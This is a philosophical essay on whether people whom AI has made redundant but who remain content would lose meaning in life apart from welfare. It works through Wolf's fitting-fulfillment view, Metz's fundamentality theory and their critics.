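# Meaning in Life as a Value Separate from Happiness in a Future Run by AI

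## Happiness, welfare and meaning, and the case to be judged

Most philosophers who write about meaning in life treat it as a value separate from happiness. They think a person can be content all their life and still have led a life without much meaning. This distinction has recently attracted attention in AI ethics. If machines take over everything people were once needed for, and do it well, people may end up happier than they have ever been. Philosophers disagree about whether those people would have lost anything, and about how much the loss would matter.

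### Contented humanity

Picture a population some generations from now. Its members are healthy, they like their lives and tell anyone who asks, and they never lack entertainment. AI systems run the laboratories, the factories and farms, the nursing homes and the ministries. Someone who feels like doing medical research may do it, but an AI has the result already or will have it by the afternoon. Call this case contented humanity: people are satisfied and lose no welfare, but AI has made their projects redundant, in the sense that nobody needs the effort they put in. (Redundancy comes in grades, since a machine that could do a task differs from one that does it, and from a world in which the need itself has gone.)

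Nyholm and Rüther (2023), in *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics*, describe a milder version of the case, a single day in a comfortable automated life. A smart fridge and an app choose breakfast. The self-driving car suggests a stop at the gym because its seat has detected a little extra weight. Work is mostly watching robots and approving what recommender systems propose. In the evening a language model drafts an affectionate message to a partner, and the couple meet only on days when software predicts that both will be in the right mood. Nyholm and Rüther ask whether such a life deserves pride and admiration.

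That picture is repellent in large part because the person is docile and has handed over choices they could easily have kept. Contented humanity need not include this docility, since its people can still pick their own breakfasts and quarrel with their own spouses. The feature to be judged is that they cannot make themselves needed.

### Happiness, welfare and final value

Happiness here means feeling good or being satisfied with one's life. It is a state of mind, and psychologists usually measure it by asking people about it.

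Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Being good *for* someone is different from being good in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good *for* the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, but whether it was good for the giver remains an open question.

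Final value is broader than welfare. A thing has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, whereas money is worth having only for what it buys. Woodard (2017), in *What Good is Meaning in Life?*, lists several kinds of final value that a life might have. It may be good for the person who lives it, or morally good, or perhaps beautiful or instructive, and these can conflict. A life could therefore lack something valuable without being any worse for the person living it. Much of the dispute is about whether meaning is one of the things a life can lack in this way.

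Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families.

*Hedonism* is the view that welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is, and John Stuart Mill added that some pleasures are of higher quality than others. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing you were attached to it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a bad mistake, because people want to do certain things, not just to experience doing them.

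*Desire theories* equate welfare with getting what one wants. The desired thing must actually happen, so a person who longs to write a great novel and only hallucinates writing one has not fulfilled that desire. Desire theorists disagree about which desires count: those a person has at the moment, those about the shape of their whole life, or those they would still have if fully informed.

*Objective-list theories* hold that certain things, typically knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people, and that their goodness does not consist merely in pleasure or satisfied desire. Critics find this elitist. Some defenders respond by adding that these goods benefit a person only when that person also enjoys or wants them.

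### What it takes to lose no welfare

Contented humanity is supposed to lose no welfare, and how much that demands depends on the theory.

A hedonist can easily grant that people in a future run by AI could be as well off as they would have been in a world where they were needed. On this view, they need only have as much pleasure, net of pain, and good entertainment might give them more. It makes no difference whether the pleasure comes from curing a disease or from playing a game about curing one.

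A desire theorist judges people's welfare by whether they get what they want. An AI that eradicates malaria fully satisfies a researcher's desire for the disease to disappear, but it frustrates her if she wants to be among the people who eradicate it. So contented humanity loses no welfare only if its people have stopped wanting to be needed, as they might well have after a generation or two, or if they get enough of the other things they want to make up for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being describes an orphan, trained as a monk from the earliest age, who is offered work as a cook or gardener outside the monastery. He has no conception of either life and chooses to stay. He gets what he wants, yet his life might have gone better outside, so some desire theorists ask instead what a person would want if fully informed. People born into contented humanity are in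 a similar position, since they have never known what it is for others to depend on their work. The description of the case leaves open whether they would want this if they knew what it was like, or would find it a burden.

Under an objective-list theory, the case may be impossible as it stands. If achievement is on the list and redundancy takes it away, people have lost part of their welfare however satisfied they are. Martin Seligman, a leading figure in positive psychology, has proposed a list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, so on his list anyone who loses meaning also loses welfare.

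The case still works if we read "no welfare lost" as a claim about the total, since more friendship, knowledge and pleasure might make up for the missing achievement. But the lost achievement then already counts as a welfare loss that other goods have offset, so anyone who also complains of lost meaning must show that they are not counting the same loss twice. Offsetting the loss may also be harder than it looks. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has suggested that balance among goods matters as well as their sum, an idea that Hammerton develops in *Well-Being and Meaning in Life*. If that is right, a life that lacks achievement needs more than an equal quantity of other goods to make up for it.

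### Meaning, and the sense of it

Meaning *in* life is the point or significance that an individual life can have. Questions about the meaning *of* life are broader, such as whether the human species has a purpose or why the universe exists. Hammerton observes that it is coherent to think people's lives become meaningful through their connection to things of value even though the universe has no ultimate point. The case of contented humanity raises only the question about individual lives.

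According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), most philosophers hold that meaning comes in degrees, so the loss in question could be partial. They also agree that love and beneficence, intellectual enquiry, and creative work are typical sources of meaning. This is a problem for contented humanity, because AI has taken over much of all three.

Felt meaning is a person's sense that their life is meaningful. Surveys measure this sense, which may be mistaken. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2007) gives examples of people overestimating and underestimating the worth of what they do. A cult member may believe that obeying the leader is worthwhile, and Tolstoy went through a period when he could see no value in his own books. Wolf ties meaning to loving engagement with worthwhile things. She says that our interest in a meaningful life is an interest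 in life actually being that way, and that feeling as though it is does not satisfy this interest. If Wolf is right, a survey in which all of contented humanity reported deeply meaningful lives would not settle whether their lives were meaningful.

What actually makes a life meaningful? Suppose a retired teacher spends two afternoons a week reading to a blind neighbour and most of her remaining time on sudoku. The reading bores her, but she keeps it up because she promised. She loves the sudoku, and it is what gets her out of bed.

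Subjectivists hold that meaning depends on the person's own attitudes, such as what she cares about or aims at. For them, the sudoku gives the teacher's life meaning and the reading does not. Objectivists think that some activities are worth doing whatever anyone feels about them, and that meaning depends at least partly on this worth. For a strict objectivist, the reading gives her life meaning and the sudoku does not. Wolf and other defenders of the hybrid view require both the attitude and the worth, so for them neither pastime gives her life meaning at present, though the reading would if she came to care about it. Some objectivists take a middle view, on which the dutiful reading already gives her life a little meaning and would give it more if she took pride in it.

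Subjectivists hold that meaning depends on a person's attitudes and aims, but they can accept that someone may be wrong to feel that her life is meaningful. If meaning comes from reaching the goals she ranks highest, she may feel it only because she wrongly believes she has reached them.

### The argument

The case for saying that contented humanity has lost something can now be put in five lines.

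1. Meaning in life is a final value.
2. Meaning is not part of welfare.
3. Meaning requires active engagement with worthwhile projects.
4. Redundancy removes that engagement.
5. So contented humanity has lost meaning, although it has lost no welfare.

The argument also assumes that people have meaning to lose. Nihilists deny this, some because they think that only God or an immortal soul could make a life meaningful and that neither exists. If they are right, AI takes no meaning away. Most writers suppose that many lives have meaning, and the dispute is mainly over the numbered premises.

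Woodard is the most useful critic of premise 1, that meaning is a final value. He points out that in ordinary thought nothing is less meaningful than meaninglessness, whereas there can always be more suffering or injustice. Meaning therefore looks unlike the other things that philosophers count as final values, and Woodard explores the possibility that its value is entirely instrumental. If it is, contented humanity could do without meaning as long as it had the benefits that meaning usually brings. Tatjana Višak treats talk of meaning as a way of referring to reasons for action, which leaves open whether meaning is a value at all.

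Premise 2, that meaning is not part of welfare, has more opponents. Kershnar, in *Meaning in Life Does Not Exist and Would Not Focus on Rationality*, denies that meaning is a value beyond the familiar ones, which include the goods on an objective list. Ben Bradley suspects that people who worry about a lack of meaning are really worried about a missing component of welfare. Antti Kauppinen keeps the concept of meaning but holds that meaning and the balance of pleasure and pain together determine welfare. Metz (2014) defends the premise in *Meaning as a Distinct and Fundamental Value*, arguing that someone who gives up a place in a lifeboat so that another can live gains meaning while giving up welfare of every kind. Metz's theory ties meaning to reason directed at the fundamental conditions of human life.

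The premise is stronger than many people who defend meaning as a value would accept. What Woodard calls the consensus view combines premise 1 with the weaker claim that meaning cannot be reduced to other kinds of final value, though it may still contribute to welfare. He notes that Wolf and Metz both think it does contribute. Someone who holds this weaker view can still say that contented humanity has lost meaning, but must then admit that welfare has been lost too, and that "no welfare lost" can be true only of total welfare. A hedonist about welfare avoids this problem, because active engagement is not a pleasure. But accepting both premises 1 and 2 means giving up welfarism, the view that welfare is the only value, and many hedonists will not want to do that.

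Subjectivists reject the word "worthwhile" in premise 3. Richard Taylor imagined the gods giving Sisyphus, who must roll a stone uphill forever, a passion for rolling stones, and thought this would transform his life for the better. Most philosophers now find that implausible, along with the idea that long-distance spitting could give a life meaning. But Evers (2017), in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value*, argues that such counterexamples do not warrant a requirement of objective value. The word "active" also has critics. Some recent writers hold that being loved can confer meaning, and one says the same of mere rest. If they are right, contented humanity keeps at least two sources of meaning that more competent machines cannot make redundant.

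Premise 4, that redundancy removes the engagement, is where AI enters the argument, and people who build AI reject it. In Life & Letters (2026), the philosopher Harvey Lederman asks whether automating work will cause an irreparable loss of value in human life, and he reports the answer of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought that life without hunting would be meaningless, yet we do not hunt and do not find our lives meaningless. This comparison is weaker than it appears, because people who gave up hunting moved to other work that somebody needed, and contented humanity has no such work.

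*Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* offers a more careful denial, arguing that a life without paid work loses specific sources of meaning but can still be meaningful enough in other ways. Nyholm and Rüther set two conditions for this kind of optimism. AI can add meaning to people's lives by freeing their time if the tasks it takes over were keeping them from something more meaningful, and if it does not take over the more meaningful activities too. In contented humanity, AI has taken over research and care as well as the drudgery, so whether premise 4 holds depends on what people can still find to do with their free time.

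## Wolf: meaning as loving engagement with worthwhile things

Premise 3, that meaning requires active engagement with worthwhile projects, comes largely from Wolf's 2007 lectures at Princeton. She begins by observing that philosophers tend to explain what people do by self-interest alone or by self-interest and duty. She thinks this leaves out many of the motives that make life worth living.

### Reasons of love

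Wolf argues that people sometimes act for what she calls reasons of love, which are distinct from self-interest and duty. When she visits her brother in hospital, she spends a depressing hour in a cramped room with someone who is irritable and in pain. She goes because she loves him, not because she thinks the visit is good for her or that duty requires it. Love is also why she stays up all night sewing her daughter's Halloween costume so that the butterfly wings will stand out at a good angle. People can have reasons of love for activities too. Someone may spend more time practising the cello or weeding a garden than is good for her, and certainly more than she is obliged to, because the music or the garden is beautiful.

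Acting out of love can go wrong. A gardener may love her plants and overwater them, and a teenager may sign over his trust fund to a cult. Wolf defends only actions done for the sake of something that deserves the love. She argues that these actions can be justified even when they are not best for either the person or the world, and that being open to reasons of love is central to our ability to live meaningful lives.

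In her commentary on the lectures, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly pointed out that someone who acts for love of art acts for the sake of art, not to make her own life meaningful. Wolf agreed, and on her view meaning comes to people who are mostly thinking about something other than meaning.

### From passion to fitting fulfillment

People who give advice about how to live often say either "find your passion" or "get involved in something larger than yourself". Wolf thinks each is partly right. She follows Aristotle in starting from what most people believe, and she reaches her own view by correcting both.

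She calls the advice about passion the Fulfillment View. Doing what one loves brings a feeling of fulfillment, the opposite of boredom and alienation. This feeling differs from ordinary pleasure. A hot fudge sundae pleases people without fulfilling them, while caring for a sick friend may fulfill someone who finds much of it painful. But the Fulfillment View is a form of hedonism, because it holds that a life's value depends only on how it feels from the inside. It implies that all equally fulfilling lives are equally good, including those of a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand and a woman whose world revolves around her goldfish.

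Wolf takes the advice about something "larger than oneself" to mean something whose value has its source outside oneself. If "larger" referred to size, Sisyphus would qualify by pushing a big enough rock. If it meant "more valuable", the advice would rule out a life spent caring for one disabled partner, whose value is presumably equal to the carer's.

Wolf combines the two in what she calls the Bipartite View, on which a meaningful life is one that the person finds fulfilling and that also connects positively with some outside value. But a life can meet these conditions for unrelated reasons. Suppose Sisyphus loves rolling his stone and, unknown to him, the stone scares away vultures that would spread disease in a nearby community. He is fulfilled and he does good, so his life is meaningful on the Bipartite View. Wolf thinks that benefits he does not care about add nothing to the meaning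 of his life, so she requires that the thing a person loves also be the thing that has worth.

Wolf's own view, fitting fulfillment, includes this link. Meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. The person must love something or be gripped by it (attraction). The thing must deserve this by a standard that does not depend only on her own opinion (worth). And she must create, protect, honour or otherwise actively affirm it, since admiring it from a distance is not enough (activity).

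Wolf later loosened the condition of attraction. Robert Adams, another commentator, raised the case of Claus von Stauffenberg, the German officer behind the failed plot to kill Hitler, whose last months were full of meaning but can hardly have felt fulfilling. Wolf agreed and now allows a range of attitudes, including both love and fulfillment. She does not think love alone is enough, because a woman may love her family and still feel trapped and empty as a housewife.

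Wolf argues that loving engagement with worthwhile things satisfies two desires. People want to be proud of their lives when they look at them from the outside, and they want not to be alone. Someone who preserves a historic building shares values with everyone who could appreciate the work, even if nobody has noticed it yet.

### Sisyphus Fulfilled

In the myth, Sisyphus's task is boring, difficult and futile. Wolf asks what changes if, as in Taylor's version, the gods put a substance in his veins that gives him a passion for the task. He is no longer bored, but the task is still futile. His life now feels as good to him as it can, so if it still lacks something, the problem must be in what he does.

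Wolf can think of only two explanations for how anyone could find stone rolling fulfilling. The substance may have deluded Sisyphus, so that he sees something in stone rolling that is not there. Or it may have diminished his intelligence and imagination, so that he no longer notices how dull the task is or compares it with anything better. Either way, he is worse off than before in at least one respect. Wolf finds delusion more plausible, because she thinks that being fulfilled by something involves seeing it as good independently of oneself. Eating a ripe peach can be an intense pleasure, but people would not naturally call it fulfilling.

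A hedonist has to say that Sisyphus is better off on the whole, because his feelings have improved and nothing else has changed. Someone who agrees with Mill that it is better to be a human unsatisfied than a pig satisfied may think the change has made things worse. Others will say that he has to roll the stone anyway and may as well enjoy it. Wolf does not decide between these views, though she suggests that even those who prefer a happy Sisyphus may agree that it would be better not to be Sisyphus at all.

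Contented humanity resembles Sisyphus Fulfilled, with generations of adjustment in place of the drug. This comparison is an inference, since Wolf's lectures are not about AI, and it fails when it reaches her explanation of his contentment, which is that he is either deluded or mentally diminished. A woman who happily spends her days on a medical problem that an AI has already solved may be neither, since she may know it has been solved and still need all her intelligence to work on it. So either she has found some worth in the work that does not depend on its being needed, or there is a third way to be fulfilled that Wolf overlooked.

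### The subjectivist reply

Taylor thought it was enough that Sisyphus now wants to do exactly what he is doing. Parmer (2021) gives a more careful defence in *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled*. Parmer distinguishes being fulfilled from feeling fulfilled, much as being in danger differs from feeling afraid. People are fulfilled by something when they care about it and do what this caring disposes them to do. On this account, however, a life gets its meaning from the process of becoming *more* fulfilled.

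On this view, something makes a person's life meaningful for her when she aims to do certain activities well and doing them well meets two requirements. First, doing them well must itself be at least part of what benefits the thing, as good conversation is part of what benefits a friend. Second, it must require her to care about the thing more deeply or richly than she has so far, or to do more of those activities. Parmer gives the example of Sophie, who has stopped caring about philosophy but keeps doing it because it mattered to her for so long. Her persistence makes her life more meaningful even if she dies before her passion returns. This explanation doesn't require philosophy to have objective value.

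Parmer then defends Sisyphus. Sisyphus's work is not futile, because his goal is to roll the stone up over and over, and he succeeds. It is not unproductive, because it produces pleasure and fulfillment. It is not pointless either, because its point is internal, as when someone goes for a walk just to go for a walk.

Parmer is right that an activity can be worth doing without leading to anything further, and Wolf should agree, since she counts running and playing the cello as worthwhile. Parmer's point about productivity is weaker, because pleasure and fulfillment are goods for Sisyphus himself, whereas Wolf asks for a value whose source lies outside him. Still, the reply shows that Wolf cannot base her verdict on futility alone. She has to say that stone rolling is not worth loving, which a subjectivist will not accept without further argument.

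Parmer's own theory gives sensible results for some lives but not for others. It implies that a life spent eating excrement has no meaning, because there is no such thing as doing this well. A concert pianist's life is more meaningful than one devoted to flip cup, a drinking game, because the piano leaves far more room to keep developing. Sisyphus gets some meaning if he learns to roll his stone better. But Parmer also accepts that a master pianist who has stopped developing adds no further meaning to her life by playing on. By the same reasoning, a man who has nursed his wife for ten years, as well and as lovingly as he ever will, adds no meaning to his life in the eleventh, which is hard to believe. A con artist who keeps refining his craft, meanwhile, seems to have a very meaningful life on this theory. Wolf avoids both results by requiring that what a person engages with be worthwhile.

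If Parmer is right, people could become redundant without losing much meaning. Parmer holds that philosophy as a practice fares better when people do it well, and not only because of what they produce. If so, the people of contented humanity could keep becoming more fulfilled by philosophy, however good the machines were at it.

Arpaly and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt also try to do without objective value. They share Wolf's doubts about the goldfish owner, but Arpaly's explanation is that keeping a goldfish doesn't really fulfill any normal adult, because it leaves her needs for intimacy and learning unmet. Wolf asks in reply what is so good about following one's nature, which might be belligerent. If Arpaly and Haidt are right, though, the question about contented humanity becomes largely the empirical one of whether people need to be needed and whether that need goes unmet.

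### Meaning as part of a person's own good

Wolf distinguishes meaning from happiness and, at the end of the lectures, from self-interest too. Readers could take this to mean that people could lose all the meaning in their lives without being worse off, in which case Wolf would support premise 2.

When Wolf sews a costume for her daughter, she acts for her daughter's sake and not her own, but it can still be good for her to have a life with such motives in it. Wolf defines self-interest in *Happiness and Meaning* (1997) as interest in one's own good. She calls meaningfulness an aspect of "an enlightened conception of self-interest", and infers that the hedonist's conception must be wrong. So people who lose meaning lose something that was good for them.

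On Wolf's account, then, premise 2 is false, and other goods would have to make up for the missing meaning. There may be no fact about whether they do. For example, adopting a child with severe disabilities may bring a great deal of meaning along with stress and pain, and Wolf thinks there may be no answer to whether this life is better for the parent than an easier, more pleasant one. If so, there may also be no answer to whether people with more pleasure and less meaning are worse off, and the stipulation that contented humanity loses no welfare would be neither true nor false. Critics who think that "meaning" is just another word for a part of welfare could also use her position.

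### Applying the conditions to contented humanity

What Wolf's three conditions imply about AI is a matter of inference, and each condition gives a different result.

People could still feel attraction to what they do in a future run by AI, but contentment does not guarantee it. People can like their lives and never lack entertainment without being gripped by anything, and their lives would be short of meaning with or without AI. A future run by AI might also give people more to love than they have now. Wolf notes that many people lack the freedom or leisure to explore activities they would love, and an automated economy could give them both.

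She adds that people cannot make themselves find something engaging. This is a problem for anyone whose work disappears in mid-career. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, argues that other sources of meaning, however plentiful, cannot make up for some of these losses, because people have formed their identities and projects around the work they had. But this is mainly a problem of the transition, since people born into contented humanity would never have had such work.

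Worth is harder to judge, but Wolf's standard is generous. She expects that almost anything a significant number of people have valued over a long time is valuable. Her examples include making art, preserving a place of natural beauty and trying to excel as a cabinetmaker or pastry chef, and she does not require these to improve anyone's welfare. In her reply to the commentators, Wolf adds that value can grow out of shared interest. Haiku presumably had no special value at first, but gained it as poets committed themselves to the form. By this standard, gardening, music and friendship would easily still count as worthwhile in a future run by AI, and people with plenty of free time might create new forms of value.

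Wolf's remarks on useless activity suggest the opposite. When she asks what is wrong with stone rolling and the other doubtful pastimes, she suggests that an activity is a better source of meaning if it is useful, and also if it is challenging. She adds that its value should be in some proportion to the time and energy a person devotes to it. The man who copies *War and Peace* may produce something of a little value, but libraries and bookshops already have the book, and he could be doing many other things.

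He is the closest example in the lectures to a worker whom machines have made redundant. Like him, a researcher who reaches a result that an AI already has adds nothing that others lack, but her work, unlike his, is difficult and develops her abilities. The complaint that she could be doing something better is also much weaker if AI has made the alternatives just as unnecessary.

Wolf has discussed people whose work comes to nothing. A handout on her essay "The Meanings of Lives" from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) lists examples under the heading "Bankrupt". One is a scientist whose life's work becomes useless when someone else announces the same breakthrough weeks before she would have made it. Another is a person who builds a company for his children, but new technology makes its product obsolete shortly before he retires.

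Wolf later took a gentler view of such a scientist. The scientist's years were not meaningless, because she took part in the larger enterprise of science and may have helped her students and colleagues. Exercising patience and creativity arguably also has value in itself. Only some of this would console a researcher in contented humanity. She is not needed in the larger enterprise either, and any students she trains will be as redundant as she is, but she can still be kind to them and exercise her talents.

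Wolf's condition of active engagement looks easy to meet, since AI does not stop anyone from playing the cello. Acting for reasons of love is harder, because those reasons aim at the good of the thing loved. If an AI could make better butterfly wings for her daughter's costume, a mother's love would seem to give her a reason to let it. A researcher who loves medicine for the patients' sake should be glad to let a machine take over if it would cure them sooner.

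*Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* makes a related objection to Wolf. Her account might explain why I want something valuable to exist, but wanting a meaningful life means wanting to produce it myself. In the article's example, two scientists, Andy and Beth, both hope to find a cure for cancer, but there is funding for only one of them. If we replace one of them with an AI that finds the cure, the other may be delighted and still feel a loss that love of the cure does not explain.

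A sister's visits to her brother in hospital are harder for AI to replace. He may want her company in particular, which an AI cannot supply. Wolf says she might even visit a friend in a coma, just to express her concern to herself.

### No finished account of worth

Whether a contented humanity has lost meaning therefore depends heavily on whether activities that nobody needs are still worth loving. Wolf admits that she has no account of objective value that satisfies her. She denies that a community can make something valuable by valuing it, since if one person can be mistaken about value, so can five thousand. She finds it more promising to link value to what a sufficiently rational, sensitive and knowledgeable judge would value. But this doesn't explain why an imaginary judge's response should make something valuable if a real person's response does not. And if the judge merely detects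 value, we still don't know what value is. She calls this an unsolved problem in philosophy.

Wolf still thinks that people can be wrong about what is worthwhile, and that they can improve their judgments by pooling their experience and criticising one another. This may be enough for ordinary purposes, but it helps less with contented humanity, because people have formed their judgments about research, care and craftsmanship in a world where others often needed the results. When we admire a medical researcher, we can't easily tell how much we admire her skill and how much we admire the cures. The fact that people have long valued research is evidence that useful research is worthwhile, but much weaker evidence that research nobody needs is worthwhile.

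Wolf also allows that new forms of value may evolve and that old ones may fade. Two people could both accept her theory of meaning even if one thinks redundant research is a worthy use of a life and the other thinks it is no better than copying out *War and Peace*.

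## Metz: meaning as reason directed at what is fundamental

Wolf requires that a meaningful activity be worthwhile, but she cannot say what makes it so. Metz tries to avoid the word "worthwhile". Landau (2013), in *Conceptualizing great meaning in life*, explains that Metz finds it circular to say that people live meaningfully by doing worthy or important things, because "worthy" and "important" are little more than synonyms of "meaningful". Metz proposes instead that in all such activities people use reason on fundamental things, by which he means things that cause or explain much of the rest of human life.

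### The fundamentality theory

Metz first proposed the theory in *The good, the true, and the beautiful* (2011) and developed it in his book *Meaning in Life* (2013). It concerns individual lives, and he leaves aside whether humanity as a whole can have meaning. Kershnar, in *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*, quotes the full statement from the book, which comes to this:

1. A person's life is more meaningful the more she uses her reason in ways that direct rationality positively towards fundamental conditions of human existence, or negatively towards whatever threatens them.
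2. She must do this without violating certain moral constraints against degrading sacrifice.
3. Her life gains meaning if its worse parts cause better ones towards the end, in a way that makes a compelling and preferably original story.
4. Her life loses meaning if she sets herself against fundamental conditions, or if its story goes badly.

For Metz, reason includes much more than argument. It covers the abilities to take in, remember, combine and evaluate information, and to adjust one's attitudes in response. An emotion counts as rational in this sense if judgment can influence it. Fear of a dog counts because it may fade once the owner explains that the dog is harmless, but a headache does not.

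People can engage positively with a fundamental condition by discovering it, learning about it, protecting it, or showing respect or appreciation for it. Metz gives these examples in his summary of his book, which opens *Reconsidering Meaning in Life*, a collection edited by Morioka (2015).

In *Fundamental conditions of human existence as the ground of life's meaning*, Metz explains "fundamental" by comparing a firm's chief executive with its janitor. The firm needs both, but the chief executive's decisions determine much else about the firm, including the janitor's job, while the janitor's work determines little. A condition can thus be necessary without being fundamental. Similarly, water's being H2O accounts for most of its other properties, while its tastelessness accounts for almost none. The conditions Metz calls fundamental include space-time and gravity for the environment people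 live in, communication and labour for the development of the species, and character for an individual life. Bad conditions such as war and neurosis also qualify, because they explain so much of human history.

The moral constraint rules out some ways of gaining meaning by doing good. Metz thinks that a doctor who kills a patient with a cold and uses the organs to save five other people gains little or no meaning in life from saving them.

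### Goodness, knowledge and beauty

Metz wants a single principle that explains why moral achievement, intellectual discovery and artistic creation can all make a life meaningful.

Much of a person's life follows from the choices she makes in light of her community's norms and values. Apartheid stunted this part of life for many black South Africans, and Nelson Mandela fought it for more than thirty years. Metz thinks that Mandela's life would have mattered much less if he had spent it trimming people's toenails or curing their bad breath, since toenails and breath have little effect on anything else. Einstein's work was significant because space and time account for so much about the world. Counting the redheads in Beiseker, Alberta, would have explained almost nothing. Picasso's *Guernica* is about war, and no one could understand much of human history while ignoring war.

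Art is the hardest of these for the theory. The philosopher Minao Kukita points to the haiku poet Basho, whose most famous poem is about the sound of a frog jumping into a pond. In *Assessing Lives, Giving Supernaturalism Its Due, and Capturing Naturalism*, Metz (2015) replies that the poem may make readers think about change, or about being absorbed in nature. If that is enough, a good poet could probably connect almost any subject with something fundamental, and the theory no longer explains why some art is better than other art. Metz's fallback is that great art is usually, though not always, about something fundamental.

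### Landau's objections

Landau thinks the theory is both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because it seems to imply that anyone who studies Einstein's work has a life of great meaning. A student with little background may work harder to understand relativity than Einstein did to discover it, and she is directing her reason at space and time. Yet nobody would say this gives her life great meaning.

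Metz agrees about the student. He now holds that great meaning requires a person to use reason well beyond what is characteristic of human beings and to make an advance by doing so.

Metz had some trouble defining an advance, and the details matter for AI. He rejects the view that a person makes an advance if things are much better than they would have been without her. On that view, someone who cures HIV gets no credit if another scientist would have done it soon afterwards, yet we rightly admire an inventor even if a rival was close behind. Metz instead compares the outcome with what would have happened if no one had made that *type* of contribution. By this definition, a person could make an advance just by pressing a button that diverts an asteroid, even with a billion others ready to press it, so he relies on the requirement of difficulty to explain why this wouldn't give her life great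 meaning.

Landau objects that the theory is too narrow because it seems to undervalue saving lives. Being alive is necessary for everything else a person does but explains very little of it, so it isn't fundamental, and Mother Teresa's rescues would seem to give her life no great meaning. Metz replies that if she had known that everyone she rescued would stay in a coma or be tortured for the rest of their lives, rescuing them would have given her life little or no meaning. Saving life therefore cannot be what matters in itself. He thinks it matters that the people rescued go on to choose their own ends and live by them, which does explain much of the course of a life.

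The altered cases show that bare survival is not enough, but they support less strongly the claim that Mother Teresa's work was directed at something fundamental. Landau had already considered the suggestion that she gave people the ability to choose, and objected that this ability is only a precondition of their particular choices.

### Love, and the villager

Kershnar thinks Metz's theory gives reasoning too large a role. He describes a peasant woman in a Jewish village who has never thought deeply about human existence and happily accepts what her rabbi tells her. She has a good marriage, three happy daughters with healthy children of their own, and a life full of laughter and tradition. Her great-granddaughter is a Harvard philosopher and a superb violinist whose ideas are widely influential. She married late, her relationship with her adopted daughter is slightly strained, and she has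 much less love and laughter. Kershnar thinks the peasant woman's life is more meaningful. If Metz replies that the philosopher's life has more meaning but the peasant woman's is better, Kershnar doesn't see why anyone should care about meaning.

Metz is not confident that the villager's life has more meaning, and he lists philosophers who would firmly say the opposite. But he denies that his theory leaves her out, because he thinks love is a collection of forms of intelligence. A person who loves someone imagines what it is like to be her, is glad or sad according to how her life goes, acts for her sake, and thinks of the two of them as "we". Metz doubts that even chimpanzees come close to humans in this. The kind of love that adds much meaning is also directed at something fundamental. It is love for the other person's character, which explains a large part of how she lives, and not just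 for her looks. Metz also counts laughter as a form of creativity, because it is a response to incongruity.

This gives the villager's life a good deal of meaning without an arbitrary exception for family. But it makes the theory less precise. If one daughter's character can be as suitable an object of reason as the structure of space-time, the theory is little help in deciding which of the two women has the more meaningful life. Metz also says that Kershnar cannot consistently judge whose life has more meaning while doubting that meaning in life exists. Kershnar can answer that he makes the comparison only for the sake of argument.

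### Meaning without fulfillment

Wolf thinks meaning requires fulfillment or a similar attitude. In *Happiness and Meaningfulness*, Metz (2009) rejects the idea that people must enjoy what gives their lives meaning. Someone may look after an elderly parent even though she would find other activities more rewarding, or fight injustice at the expense of her peace of mind. Artists have produced great work while severely depressed. Metz thinks such lives are meaningful, and he cites John Stuart Mill and Vincent van Gogh as real examples. He accepts that happiness can add to meaning, and that a person too depressed to get out of bed will find it hard to do anything meaningful. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that satisfaction is a small but essential part of meaning, since meaning would still consist mostly of something else.

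Wolf's case of the unfulfilled housewife illustrates the disagreement. On Metz's theory, the housewife's love for her family should give her life meaning no matter how empty she feels, as long as she uses her intelligence to support them.

### The ditch-digger

Metz separates the *bearer* of meaning, the thing that has it, from the *source*, whatever the bearer's meaning depends on. The bearer is usually an action, in a broad sense that includes deliberating. The source often lies outside the action.

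Suppose a man digs a ditch to protect his community from a flood. The digging may have some meaning just because he intends to help. It has more if the ditch is likely to work, and more still if it holds back the water. His effort may be the same each time, so the difference must come from something else. If he instead waved a wand he believed to be magic, his intention would be just as good, but Metz thinks the waving would have virtually no meaning. An action's causes also matter, so creative work that follows years of training has more meaning than the same work produced by taking a pill.

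One could object that the bearer of meaning is the whole sequence of intention, action and result, in which case meaning would not depend on anything outside it. Metz replies that when an attempt fails, people say "that was pointless" about the attempt rather than the whole sequence.

Happiness has no such structure. If electrodes give someone exactly the sensation of listening to music, she is just as happy as if an orchestra were playing. So two people could have the same experiences, make the same efforts and be equally happy, while one of them had a more meaningful life because of what was going on around her. AI could therefore, at least in principle, make what people do less meaningful without changing anything in their minds.

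### Why meaning is not pleasure

Several other differences between meaning and happiness follow from this one. Metz understands happiness roughly as pleasant experience. People can take pride in a meaningful action and others can admire them for it, but it makes no sense to admire someone merely for feeling pleasure. Events after a person's death can also add meaning to her life, though not happiness.

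People also seem to care differently about when pleasure and meaning occur. Suppose someone wakes up after surgery with temporary amnesia and doesn't know whether they had a great deal of pleasure yesterday or will have a little tomorrow. Metz expects most people to prefer the little that is still to come. But if the choice is between having saved a life yesterday and helping an old lady across the street tomorrow, he expects most to prefer having saved the life.

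The difference most relevant to AI is that a person's happiness could come entirely from factors outside her control, such as a machine that stimulates her brain. Metz thinks luck alone could never make her life meaningful, because she has to act, and the actions must be her own rather than the product of someone else's manipulation. If he is right, AI could simply give people happiness but could at most give them opportunities for meaning. An example in his 2015 replies somewhat weakens his claim about luck. A drunk driver kills a young woman, and her family then campaigns successfully against drunk driving. Metz thinks her life gains some significance, although she did nothing to bring this about.

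### Why meaning is not objective well-being

Someone could accept that meaning differs from pleasure in all these ways and still suspect, as Kershnar does, that talk of meaning adds nothing to the goods on an objective list. Metz answers that people can gain meaning by giving up such goods.

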